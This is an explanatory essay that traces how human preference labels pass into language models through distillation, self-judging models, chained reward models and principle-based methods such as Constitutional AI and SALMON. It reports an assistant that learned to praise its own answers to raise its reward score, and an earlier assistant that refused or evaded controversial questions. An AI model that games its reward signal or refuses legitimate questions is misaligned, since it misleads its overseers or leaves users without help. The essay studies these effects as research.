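Imitating the top-rated answers made the model worse, while DPO on the same dataset raised its MT-Bench score. This suggests that the model learned something from the contrast between top-rated and rejected answers that it did not learn from the top-rated answers alone. Tunstall and colleagues describe the gain from DPO as large on both tests, but on AlpacaEval it is 0.4 percentage points, well within the margin of error. The final model, which had three passes of DPO instead of one, did better on both tests.

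GPT-4 both supplied the training ratings and evaluated the trained model. A model trained towards GPT-4's preferences should score well when GPT-4 is the judge, even if human readers would see little difference. Tunstall and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study, noting that GPT-4 is known to favour both models distilled from it and long answers that may be wrong.

Their sample outputs suggest that DPO changed other behavior too. Asked to "roast" the user, the version trained only on UltraChat insulted the user's taste in music and cooking. After DPO, the model offered constructive criticism and advice on time management. Asked for a scam text message, both versions wrote one, but the DPO version added a disclaimer that the message was for educational purposes. Cui and colleagues had not deliberately included any safety conversations, so the politeness may have come from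 GPT-4's ratings or from the manner of the higher-rated answers. A few hand-picked samples can't show which explanation is right, or whether the change was general.

### Models that judge themselves

Developers can also have the student grade its own answers instead of using an outside judge. Any human feedback behind the grades then comes from the student's training before the grading began. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They argued that human preference data limits how good a reward model can become, and wanted a judge that would improve along with the student.

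Yuan and colleagues began with the base version of Llama 2 70B, which had no preference training, and trained it on two small sets of human data. The first consisted of 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, all ranked highest by human annotators. The second consisted of 1,630 examples that taught the model to judge answers. To make these, they had a version of the model trained on the first set write justifications and scores for other Open Assistant answers, and kept the outputs whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as the human annotators had.

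After that, the model supplied its own labels. It wrote four answers to each new prompt and gave each one three scores out of 5, using a written rubric that awarded points for qualities such as relevance, completeness and usefulness. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a pair for DPO. The first round produced 3,964 pairs, and the improved model produced 6,942 more for a second round.

With GPT-4 as the judge, the model from the first round won 55.5% of its comparisons with its predecessor and lost 11.7%. The model from the second round won 47.7% of its comparisons with the first-round model and lost 12.5%. The gains did not extend to mathematics and logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helped the model make better use of its existing knowledge.

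The main audit entry is "direct" because Yuan and colleagues used human rankings to select both the answers and the judging examples. They state that they rely on human-annotated seed data. The 10,906 pairs the model labelled for itself contain no new human comparisons, but they extend the influence of the earlier ones, along with that of pretraining and the rubric.

Two other models also took part. Llama 2-Chat 70B, which had RLHF, wrote the new prompts. Claude 2, which Tunstall and colleagues list as an RLHF model, compared saved versions of the student to decide when to stop training. Neither can have passed on much human feedback. A prompt determines what the student practises without showing it a preferred answer, and picking one of eight saved versions, for example, conveys at most three bits of information. Yuan and colleagues also showed that the student could write the prompts itself.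 Still, the phrase "the model provides its own rewards" leaves out the roles of Llama 2-Chat and Claude 2.

The choice of starting model would matter far more. If Yuan and colleagues had run the same loop from Llama 2-Chat, the judge would already have been shaped by more than a million human preference annotations collected by Meta. The description of the loop would hardly have changed, since the model would still write answers, score them and train on the results. The first thing to check about a self-judging method is therefore whether the starting checkpoint is a base model or a chat model, because a phrase such as "no additional human data" could describe either.

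Adding more layers of self-judgment doesn't change this. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes an extension in which the model evaluates its own judgments as a "meta-judge". That may make the judge more consistent, but the meta-judge is the same model with the same training history. The paper's own method has the model judge individual steps in mathematical reasoning, where earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly. Raters' tastes should matter less in judging these steps, because a step in a calculation is usually right or wrong.

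### Newer ways of scoring

According to Lambert, language models became dependable judges only with the GPT-4 generation, and models such as GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 2 were too unreliable to supervise a training pipeline. Most early judges that were reliable enough were therefore commercial assistants. He reports that in academic studies synthetic preference data performs about as well as human data. But the judges that produced the synthetic data may themselves have been preference-trained, so this result doesn't show that developers could have done without human comparisons.

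Some recent pipelines have a preference-trained model score individual words. In on-policy distillation, the developer can score the student's own answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by comparing the probabilities that the teacher and the student gave to that token. The score for a token $a$ is

$$\text{score}(a) = \ln \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(a)}{p_{\text{student}}(a)}$$

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the answer so far. Suppose the student has written "The pumpkin" and continues with "might". If the teacher gave that word a probability of 0.6 and the student gave it 0.2, the score is about 1.1, and training makes "might" more likely. If the student had written "bursts", with a probability of 0.1 from the teacher and 0.4 from the student, the score would be about −1.4. A teacher with a taste for hedging can thus correct the student word by word, without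 writing an answer or giving a verdict.

Lambert names Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as models trained with newer forms of distillation. For MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the developers combined several specialist teachers. A mathematics specialist may have learned mostly from problems with checkable answers, while a chat specialist may have learned much more from raters, so an audit would need a separate entry for each teacher.

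Lambert describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, also used self-judging to train its commercial coding model, Composer 2.5. Cursor started from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and had the model review its own attempts at coding tasks, using a prompt that listed common bugs. It then used this feedback, along with other signals such as whether the code was correct, to train the model further.

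The list of bugs and the correctness checks leave little room for raters' tastes. But any preferences Composer 2.5 inherited from Kimi K2.5 could still affect its reviews, so its audit entry depends on Moonshot's records as well as Cursor's. Moonshot is one of the three firms that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude. Anthropic has not shown publicly that Claude's answers were used to train K2.5. If they were, and the accusation is true, the people who compared answers for Anthropic may have slightly influenced how Cursor's model reviews its own code.

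## Reused reward models and the human preference data inside them

Every reward model starts with preference data, and developers who release one openly usually name the datasets they trained it on. This makes a reused reward model easier to trace than a judge such as GPT-4, whose developer keeps its comparison data private. An auditor can often trace the reward model's scores to specific sets of human choices, and sometimes count those choices.

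### What human labels added to UltraRM

Cui and colleagues also trained a reward model, UltraRM, on their UltraFeedback dataset. One version learned only from GPT-4's ratings. The main version also learned from three public sets of human choices: Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, OpenAI's summary comparisons, and Stanford's SHP, which is based on community votes.

To test the two versions, Cui and colleagues had each score two answers to the same prompt. They checked whether the answer people had preferred got the higher score. Random guessing would be right half the time.

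| Human-labelled test | GPT-4 ratings only | With three human datasets added | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 66.7% | 71.0% | 4.3 |
| OpenAI Summarization | 66.8% | 74.0% | 7.2 |
| Stanford SHP | 68.4% | 73.7% | 5.3 |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 65.1% | 65.2% | 0.1 |
| Average | 66.8% | 71.0% | 4.2 |

The three tests with clear gains come from the same collections as the added training data. Neither version was trained on WebGPT, where people chose between answers to questions that call for a web search, and the extra human data made almost no difference on that test. Cui and colleagues took this as a sign that UltraFeedback generalises well. The result also suggests that much of the average gain came from learning the preferences of particular groups of raters, such as what OpenAI's raters wanted from a summary, but one such test isn't enough to rule out a more general benefit.

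Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found a similar pattern when they trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public datasets. One dataset held 100,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. The reward model trained on it scored 69.4% on a test made of human choices from the same site, the best result from any single dataset. But it averaged 61.7% over seven tests, while the model trained on a version of UltraFeedback averaged 68.8%. Several of the other tests are about correctness or safety, so the votes may be good data for a narrower purpose.

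Both UltraRM versions relied on human feedback at least indirectly, because GPT-4, which supplied ratings for their training, had been through RLHF. The table therefore compares secondhand feedback alone with secondhand and direct feedback together. It can't show how well UltraRM would have done with ratings from a judge that had no preference training.

Cui and colleagues also used UltraRM to choose among answers from their chat model, UltraLM-13B. Keeping the answer UltraRM scored highest out of 16 raised the model's win rate against text-davinci-003 from 76.5% to 91.5%, as judged by GPT-4. If another team downloaded UltraRM and did the same, the three human datasets would be listed as "secondhand" instead of "direct", although they would influence the choice of answers in exactly the same way.

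### From HelpSteer to Skywork-Reward

Developers also train new reward models on the output of old ones, which lengthens the chain between the original human feedback and the final model. One such chain starts with HelpSteer, a human-labelled dataset from NVIDIA, and ends with a Swiss language model released in 2025.

HelpSteer is one of eight sources that Dong and colleagues combined into Preference 700K, a mixture of about 700,000 comparisons. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the team behind Skywork-Reward-V2, lists the sources, which also include Anthropic's comparisons, SHP and UltraFeedback. It reports that language models wrote about 90% of the answers and that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rather than people, supplied more than half of the labels.

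Dong and colleagues trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on this mixture, and some of them then turned it into ArmoRM. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes how they froze the network and trained a new last layer, which turns the network's internal features into 19 scores for qualities such as honesty, verbosity and safety. Another component weights the scores according to the prompt.

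Because the network was frozen, all 19 scores relied on features it had already learned, either in pretraining or from Preference 700K. ArmoRM's entry is both "direct" and "secondhand" because the model contains a network that Dong and colleagues trained on both human choices and GPT-4's choices.

Some reward models compare answers instead of scoring them one at a time. *LLM-Blender* (2023) describes a ranker that processes two answers together, a method that led to the reward model PairRM. Auditing a model trained with PairRM would again require finding out whose choices the ranker was trained on.

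The name of a human-labelled dataset can also mislead an auditor. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) describes an experiment with prompts from HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer. The researchers generated two new answers to each prompt, used a mix of ArmoRM's scores to decide which was better, and trained a small Llama model on the results. The people who had rated HelpSteer2's original answers did not rate the new ones, so the right entry is "secondhand".

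Magpie is a family of datasets that no person wrote or judged. Its developers gave Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct models, ranging from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, only the opening of their conversation template. The models generated plausible user requests and then answered them. For the preference version, the developers used ArmoRM to score five answers to each request, and kept the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected.

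This rule keeps the order of the scores but discards the size of the gaps between them. Suppose two of five cannonball answers hedge, the five are otherwise equally good, and ArmoRM scores hedged answers slightly higher. The chosen answer will then always be a hedged one and the rejected answer a blunt one. The pair would be the same if ArmoRM strongly preferred hedging.

*Magpie* (2024) contrasts its alignment process, which used at most 400,000 examples, with the more than 10 million used for the official aligned models. But official Llama models that had already been preference-tuned generated Magpie's examples. As with Alpaca, the count excludes the data used to train the teacher. ArmoRM's scores are enough to make Magpie's preference pairs secondhand, regardless of what Meta's records would add.

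Liu and colleagues then used Magpie to train Skywork-Reward, whose larger version took first place on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models. They list who labelled each part of the data:

| Source | Pairs | Labelled by | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie, four datasets | 59,539 | ArmoRM | 73% |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 | 10% |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People | 9% |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | People | 8% |

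On this count, people labelled 17% of the pairs. That share includes pairs from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset whose labels record whether a request is harmful and whether an answer refuses it. Labelling it did not require anyone to compare two answers. Liu and colleagues made the pairs by rule, preferring a refusal for harmful requests and a helpful answer for harmless ones. Only HelpSteer2, in which people rated several answers to the same prompt, clearly contains human preferences between answers.

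Liu and colleagues also used a reward model to select which human labels to train on. When they trained on all the adversarial WildGuardMix pairs, general performance fell by more than safety improved, so they kept only the pairs that an earlier version of Skywork-Reward had ranked correctly.

They also chose Magpie pairs by their ArmoRM scores, taking the top 30% in mathematics and in programming and the top 10% of everything else. ArmoRM often scored answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama above those from the 70-billion-parameter models. They attributed this to a bias and subtracted up to 0.1 from the scores before selecting. Only 42 pairs from the smallest model remained.

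About half of the selected Magpie pairs are mathematical, and another 14% involve programming. These pairs leave less room for raters' tastes than advice or creative writing would, though ArmoRM scored the answers without checking whether they were correct.

Most of Skywork-Reward's training labels came from ArmoRM, but the two models compute their scores differently. *reward-lens* (2026) measures how far through each network the gap between two answers' scores first reaches half its final size. In Skywork-Reward this happens about 90% of the way through, while in ArmoRM it happens earlier and varies much more from pair to pair. The final gaps are also about a hundred times larger in Skywork-Reward. These differences are unsurprising, because the models have different designs and a chosen-or-rejected label contains no information about how ArmoRM arrived at it.

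Some data may have passed from one model to another without being listed as a dataset. The RewardBench team told Liu and colleagues that about 5,000 of the Magpie prompts might overlap with its test questions. The team suspected that Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B on those prompts and that the model had reproduced them when generating Magpie. Nobody confirmed this. Surprisingly, when Liu and colleagues removed the affected pairs and retrained their reward models, the models scored about half a point higher.

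### HelpSteer2 and Nemotron-4 340B

HelpSteer2 has been influential despite containing only about 10,000 pairs of answers. Its prompts come mostly from ShareGPT. People wrote some of the answers, and six models wrote the rest, five of them from NVIDIA's own Nemotron series. Human annotators rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

The dataset contributed to NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which scored 92.2% on RewardBench and which Liu and colleagues call the strongest reward model on that benchmark before their own. So a developer can get a very good reward model from a human dataset smaller than the one behind InstructGPT, and use it to score any number of machine-written answers.

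The small dataset doesn't fully explain Nemotron's results, though. In their 2025 comparison of public datasets, Liu and colleagues trained a much smaller reward model on HelpSteer2 alone. It scored 83.7% on RewardBench and averaged 63.6% over the seven tests, against 69.4% for the best public mixture. Nemotron's 340 billion parameters probably account for much of the difference between the two models. A few thousand ratings can't teach a network much mathematics or history, but they may be enough to teach it which parts of its existing knowledge to reward.

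### How Skywork-Reward-V2 spread human labels over millions of pairs

For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues collected 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million for training. Language models had written the prompts or answers in over 99% of them. The team used the Skywork-Reward data as the seed and added Preference 700K in the next stage, which gave the older human choices another route into the training data.

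In the first stage, language models described each pair, noting how objective and controversial the question was and what a user would want from a good answer. Human annotators checked some of these descriptions and made a final choice for each pair, producing a "gold" set. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs, tested it on the gold set and looked for new pairs that resembled the ones it got wrong.

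For each human-labelled pair, the researchers chose how many similar pairs to retrieve based on $p$, the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice. If $p$ was 0.5 or lower, they retrieved eight. If $p$ was higher, meaning the model had predicted the human choice correctly, they retrieved $8(1-p)$, rounded up, which is two when $p = 0.75$. Language models then labelled the new pairs, with human-labelled examples of similar pairs in the prompt. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

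The second stage involved no human annotators. Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the gold set alone and used it to filter tens of millions of existing pairs. They kept a pair only if its original label agreed with this model and with either the language-model judges or the best reward model from the first stage.

A filter like this can spread a small number of human choices very widely. Take a pool of pairs that each set a hedged answer against a blunt one. Let $q$ be the share of original labels that favour the hedged answer, and $g$ the share of pairs in which the gold model favours it. If the two are independent, and if we ignore the additional check, the share of surviving labels that favour hedging is

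$$\frac{qg}{qg + (1-q)(1-g)}$$

When the pool is evenly divided, this equals $g$. A gold model that favours hedging 80% of the time would leave a dataset that does the same, even though no annotator had looked at any of the pairs. If 60% of the original labels already favoured hedging, the dataset would favour it 86% of the time.

Liu and colleagues measured some of this influence by having language models relabel the gold pairs. On their own, the models matched the human choice for 75% of the objective pairs and 63% of the subjective ones. With human guidance and retrieved examples, they matched it for 93% and 84%. This is fairly direct evidence that human labels changed the machine labels, at least on pairs similar to ones people had already judged.

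Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. The paper puts the human-verified total at fewer than 500,000 pairs, but the weekly rate implies roughly 80,000 to 120,000, less than 0.5% of the final 26 million. The annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs, so the gold model had fewer human choices on matters of taste to learn from.

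These annotators also had a lot of help. They could consult search engines and models such as GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, as long as they made the final decision themselves. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues compared three ways of working, starting from a reward model that averaged 71.0 on their benchmarks:

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
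| Machine-written descriptions and guidelines as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Search engines and language models as well | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that human curation is crucial. In another of their experiments, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, filtering by annotators without aids added 0.4, and filtering by annotators with aids added 2.3. The benefit therefore seems to come from people and models working together. If the assisting models influenced a person's choice, the models' own preference training may have influenced it too. The gold labels therefore count as "direct" feedback but may contain some secondhand feedback.

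A reward model can also avoid faults that its predecessors had. RM-Bench, one of the seven tests, includes hard cases in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward got 49.3% of these right, about chance. Its successor of the same size got 86.5%, even though Liu and colleagues had started from the same data. So an auditor who finds a bias in an early reward model can't assume that every later one shares it.

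### Apertus

The Swiss AI Initiative used Skywork-Reward-V2 as a ready-made reward model when developing Apertus, its open model. According to *Apertus* (2025), the reward model scored answers to 380,537 prompts. Some answers came from Llama and Qwen models, and ten per prompt came from Apertus itself, after it had learned from demonstrations but before any preference training.

The developers didn't train on the raw scores. They turned each one into a rank among Apertus's own ten answers:

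$$R_q(x,y) = \frac{\text{number of the ten answers that score no higher than } y}{10}$$

If the hedged cannonball answer scores at least as high as seven of the ten, its reward is 0.7. Doubling all of Skywork's scores, or adding 100 to each, would not change this reward. Apertus could therefore learn which answers Skywork-Reward-V2 ranked higher, but not how far apart their scores were.

The developers noted that ready-made reward models generally do not account for the values of a particular population, so they used a different method for 72,698 prompts that they classed as controversial. For these, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B rated answers from 1 to 9 against the Swiss AI Charter, a set of 11 principles based on Swiss constitutional values. In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, agreement with the principles averaged 97.3% among those who took a side. The human input here was approval of written principles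 rather than comparisons of answers.

Qwen3-32B also decided which prompts were controversial. In a test of 800 prompts, its classifications matched human labels 73% of the time. The volunteers who supplied those labels agreed with one another only 66% of the time, so some controversial prompts probably went to Skywork-Reward-V2 along with the uncontroversial ones.

Apertus's developers also removed names such as "OpenAI" and "Anthropic" from the demonstration data, partly so that the model wouldn't copy other assistants' style or misstate where it came from. This could make other models' influence harder to spot in its answers, since their phrasing can remain after their names are removed. An auditor can still look up the sources, because the developers published the list of datasets.

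With every link in place, the chain looks like this:

| Link | Where its preference labels or scores come from | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Preference 700K: people, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Direct and secondhand |
| Magpie preference pairs | ArmoRM | Secondhand |
| Skywork-Reward | ArmoRM, GPT-4, HelpSteer2's annotators | Direct and secondhand |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Human annotators, language models, earlier reward models | Direct and secondhand |
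| Apertus, ordinary prompts | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Secondhand |
| Apertus, controversial prompts | Qwen3-32B, guided by the charter | Depends on Qwen3-32B's own training |

### How little human preference data is public

This chain is unusually well documented, but the records are closed wherever GPT-4 supplied a label. Other reward models are harder to trace from the start. Liu and colleagues report that the developers of InternLM2-Reward trained it on 2.4 million non-public pairs, some labelled by people and some by models. For Llama 2, Meta combined about 1.5 million public comparisons with 1.4 million of its own. Its reward model beat UltraRM on all three tests used for both, but Meta didn't release the model.

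By 2026, no open model had come with a full public record of its human preference data. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert names two more NVIDIA datasets, HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference, as the largest recent human preference datasets released for models.

Part of the reason is commercial. Developers usually buy comparisons from specialist companies, and Lambert reports that the default contracts often forbid the buyer to publish them. He calls a contract worth about $500,000 small. Few companies would want to give away data that expensive, even if the contract allowed it.

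Purchase records wouldn't show whether human comparisons influenced a final model. Lambert thinks it likely that developers have spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never did. Chat products also collect preferences by showing users two answers and recording which one they pick. Depending on the product, the company may train on those choices or only use them to compare models, and an outsider usually can't tell which.

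These gaps affect some audit entries more than others. A single documented human dataset is enough to establish "direct" or "secondhand", but "none found" requires a complete history of every teacher, judge and reward model. An auditor will therefore find human feedback most easily in the pipelines whose developers disclose the most. Apertus gets a clear "secondhand" because its developers named their reward model, and Liu and colleagues had named many of their sources. A commercial model trained on millions of private comparisons might get only "not disclosed". The largest collections of human choices may well belong to the companies that publish the least about them, so a careless reader of a table of these entries could mistake open models' fuller disclosure for greater dependence on human raters.

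## What three principle-based methods took from human raters

A developer can write down what a good answer should be like and have a language model apply those rules to thousands of answers, instead of collecting human comparisons. Constitutional AI, SELF-ALIGN and SALMON, three methods from 2022 and 2023, relied on this idea. The paper on each method reports how little human labelling it needed. Each figure is accurate for what it covers, but the papers count different things, and two of the three methods trained on more than a hundred thousand human comparisons.

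### Constitutional AI

Anthropic had earlier used human comparisons to train an assistant to be both helpful and harmless. It often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could give evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) attributed this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive answers to harmful requests. They wanted an assistant that would explain its objections instead, and they wanted to train it without any human labels for harm.

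The researchers began with a model trained with RLHF for helpfulness only, and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. One prompt was a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then had the model point out anything harmful or illegal in its answer and rewrite the answer to remove it. In the rewritten answer, the model described hacking as an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The model did this critique and revision four times for each prompt, each time with a principle picked at random from a set of 16.

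Next, they trained a different pretrained model to imitate the revised answers. To keep it helpful, they added the RLHF model's answers to ordinary requests. The training set had four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts about harm and two answers for each of 135,296 ordinary prompts. The RLHF model wrote all of these answers, about a million in total. The student had no preference training of its own at this point, but like Alpaca, it learned from a preference-trained teacher.

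In the feedback stage, the student wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model chose between them. In the main version of the method, the feedback model was a pretrained model with no RLHF. It read a few worked examples, the conversation, the two answers and one principle from a second set of 16. One of the 16 principles was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

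Bai and colleagues recorded how probable the feedback model found each option, as well as which it favoured. If it gave the two options probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the label was

$$t = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

A reward model fits a soft label $t$ best when $r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$. The best gap between the two scores is therefore about 0.85 for a label of 0.7, whereas an all-or-nothing label would push the scores apart without limit. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones.

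The reward model learned from 182,831 of these machine comparisons, all about harmlessness, and 135,296 human comparisons, all about helpfulness. People therefore made about 43% of the comparisons. The claim to have used no human labels for harm is correct. The abstract also says "the only human oversight" came from a list of principles, but this is true only of harmlessness, not of the assistant as a whole. The introduction makes clear that the helpfulness labels were human.

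In another version, the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose. Bai and colleagues used the helpful RLHF model for this because it usually wrote better reasoning than a pretrained one. The harmlessness labels are therefore secondhand, since they came from a model trained on human feedback. Writing out the reasoning also tended to make the model nearly certain of one answer, which led to more extreme behaviour after training. The researchers therefore kept every label between 0.4 and 0.6, so that however certain the model was, a label called for a gap of at most 0.41 between the reward scores of the two responses.

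### Could a pretrained model do the raters' job?

Before relying on machine labels, Bai and colleagues tested whether models could recognise the better of two answers. They used 438 pairs that Anthropic researchers had written and ranked, about half of them new and deliberately difficult. In some of the new pairs, the researchers ranked an evasive answer below one that was harmless and helpful.

Bai and colleagues tested reward models trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons on pairs of responses, and gave the same pairs as multiple-choice questions to pretrained language models and helpful RLHF models. The larger language models were considerably more accurate when they wrote out their reasoning. From the trend, Bai and colleagues expected pretrained models with more than 52 billion parameters to rival the reward models.

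This suggests that a model can learn to recognise harm mostly from pretraining, but it doesn't settle whether RLHF makes a model a better labeller. Bai and colleagues drew conclusions about model size and reasoning, and the only advantage they mention for the RLHF model is the quality of its written reasoning.

The principles can't have supplied the whole definition of harm either. They use words such as "unethical" and "toxic" without explaining them, and the revised answers scored about the same for harmlessness however many principles the researchers used. The models must already have learned something about what those words cover, most likely in pretraining, since the raters behind the helpful RLHF model had judged only helpfulness.

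The finished assistant also behaved differently from one trained on the crowdworkers' harmlessness labels. It was almost never evasive, and crowdworkers rated it as more harmless. But for this test, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were equally harmless. The people who labelled the older assistant's training data had not been told to do this, so the comparison favoured the new assistant. Even so, the change in behaviour is fairly good evidence that the machine labels did more than reproduce the earlier raters' choices.

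Bai and colleagues thought that a pretrained model with extensive prompting could probably learn to be helpful without human feedback as well, but they left that for future work.

### SELF-ALIGN

Sun and colleagues tried it the following year, starting from Meta's base model LLaMA-65b. They argued that Constitutional AI depends on RLHF because the model that critiques itself must already have been through RLHF. That is a little too strong. Bai and colleagues did use such a model, but they had suggested that any model trained to follow instructions might do.

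SELF-ALIGN has four stages. In the first, the base model generates requests by the Self-Instruct method, using the same 175 seed tasks. Sun and colleagues added 20 prompts about things a model can't reliably answer, such as legal questions and future events. The base model produced 366,718 requests from the combined 195 seed prompts.

In the second stage, the base model, LLaMA, answers the requests. The prompt for each request includes 16 principles and five worked examples. Each example contains a question, "internal thoughts" that name the relevant principles, and a suitable answer. In one, a user asks who will be president of the United States in 2025. The thoughts cite the principles on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge, and the answer explains that the assistant can't predict this. LLaMA follows the same pattern for the new request. After removing poor answers, Sun and colleagues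 had 258,878 pairs of requests and answers.

In the third stage, Sun and colleagues trained the base model on these answers with the principles, examples and thoughts removed, so that it learned to answer in the same way without them. The resulting model was often too brief, so in the fourth stage they prompted it to write longer answers, collected 358,777 of them and trained the base model again on those. They called the final assistant Dromedary.

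SELF-ALIGN avoids the usual routes for secondhand feedback. The answers came from LLaMA and from models trained on LLaMA's own answers, so no preference-trained teacher wrote them. The method uses no reward model, and it needs no judge to choose between answers because the model reads the principles before it answers. The audit entry for the main training data is "none found". The seed prompts, principles and examples total 216 items, so the claim of fewer than 300 lines of human annotation holds.

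### What SELF-ALIGN borrowed from other assistants

Earlier assistants had some influence on Dromedary. Sun and colleagues took inspiration for their principles from Constitutional AI, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot and research on prompting. The answer about the president begins "As an AI language model", a phrase they had probably seen in ChatGPT's replies. They also added 910 short pairs, adapted from the Vicuna project, to help the model identify itself correctly.

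The 910 pairs matter least because they made up only about 0.4% of the data in the third stage, and Sun and colleagues do not mention using them in the fourth. It isn't clear who wrote the originals, so a strict audit would list their source as not disclosed.

The worked examples could have had a much larger effect, because the base model imitated them more than a quarter of a million times. If LLaMA's prompt contains an answer that declines to predict the next president, LLaMA may well decline to predict what the cannonball will do to the pumpkin. Dromedary would then learn to hedge, even though nobody had preferred a hedged answer to a blunt one. If the researchers picked up this style from ChatGPT, the preferences of ChatGPT's raters could have reached Dromedary through the researchers' idea of how an assistant should sound. None of the audit entries covers this kind of influence, because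 it passes through a person instead of directly from one model to the other.

This route is probably narrow, because five examples and 16 principles can convey broad habits, such as refusing illegal requests, admitting ignorance and answering in numbered points, but not the many small trade-offs in tens of thousands of comparisons. A thoughtful person might also have written most of the principles without ever having used a chatbot.

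Dromedary's results fit this reading. On a multiple-choice test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it improved on plain LLaMA mainly in harmlessness, which rose from 71% to 91%, while honesty and helpfulness each rose by two points. With GPT-4 as the judge, Dromedary beat Alpaca and text-davinci-003 but lost to ChatGPT and Vicuna. It was weakest against those two on questions about knowledge, role play, common sense and writing.

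Some of that gap may come from ChatGPT's raters, though its demonstrations or GPT-4's preferences among answers could also explain it. A few hundred lines of human writing were enough to teach a base model when to refuse, but they didn't make it as good as a model trained to imitate ChatGPT.

### SALMON and its adjustable reward model

Sun and colleagues added reinforcement learning to this approach later in 2023. They noted that most earlier work on AI feedback had started from models trained with RLHF and so inherited their dependence on human comparisons. They announced a "definitive confirmation" that AI feedback could fully replace RLHF for a model trained from scratch.

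Sun and colleagues trained the base model LLaMA-2-70b on its own answers, using an improved version of SELF-ALIGN with six worked examples. They took the prompts from public collections, including ShareGPT, but discarded the answers that came with them. The trained model, or supervised checkpoint, then wrote pairs of answers to about 9,800 further prompts and judged them itself.

The checkpoint compared each pair of answers under ten separate principles, such as honesty, conciseness and creativity. For each principle, Sun and colleagues measured how much more probability the checkpoint assigned to one choice than the other. They repeated the comparison with the answers in the opposite order and averaged the results to cancel out any bias toward the first answer.

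SALMON's reward model scores each answer against a list of principles it receives as input, whereas an ordinary reward model learns one fixed standard for a good answer. To train it, Sun and colleagues picked several principles at random for each training pair of answers and reversed some of them. The principle on which the two answers differed most then determined which was labeled better.

Suppose the checkpoint scores the hedged cannonball answer 2 points higher on honesty and the blunt one 3 points higher on conciseness. If the list contains honesty and conciseness, the blunt answer wins, because the difference in conciseness is larger. If the list contains honesty and the opposite of conciseness, the hedged answer wins. The label for the same two answers depends on the list, so the reward model has to use the principles to predict it.

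This let the researchers correct faults by writing a sentence. During reinforcement learning, the assistant had started praising its own answers, which raised its score, so they added a principle against commenting on one's own response. They tested the change on human-labelled pairs, after adding a boastful sentence designed to mislead the reward model. The reward model matched the human choice 17.3% of the time with ordinary helpfulness principles and 89.8% of the time with the new principle.

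In ordinary RLHF, developers usually correct such faults by collecting new comparisons of the model's latest answers. According to Sun and colleagues, Meta did this weekly for LLaMA-2-Chat. Avoiding that work does save effort, and *SALMON* claims this saving in its abstract, which mentions less reliance on "online" human preferences.

### Newly collected and reused labels

In their comparison of human supervision, Sun and colleagues list six demonstrations and zero preference annotations for the finished assistant, Dromedary-2. But their description of the training data shows that the reward model was first trained on 160,000 human comparisons from Anthropic and 160,000 pairs from SHP, the Stanford dataset that Cui and colleagues also used for UltraRM. These were part of SALMON's own training data, so the audit entry is "direct".

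Sun and colleagues describe the SHP pairs as synthetic, which is misleading because people wrote the comments and cast the votes that rank them. SHP takes two comments under the same Reddit post and treats the one with the higher vote score as the better answer. It uses only pairs in which the higher-scoring comment was the newer one, because an older comment has had more time to collect votes. The preference is inferred from these votes, since no rater compared the two comments side by side for the dataset.

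The zero probably means that Sun and colleagues collected no labels for this project. That would match the LLaMA-2-Chat row, which counts only Meta's new annotations, not the public comparisons Meta also used.

The row for Guanaco, another open assistant, does include reused labels. It lists 9,846 demonstrations, all of which Guanaco's developers took from Open Assistant's existing public collection. If Sun and colleagues had counted reused labels for their own model too, they would have listed 160,000 instead of zero, or 320,000 with the Reddit pairs.

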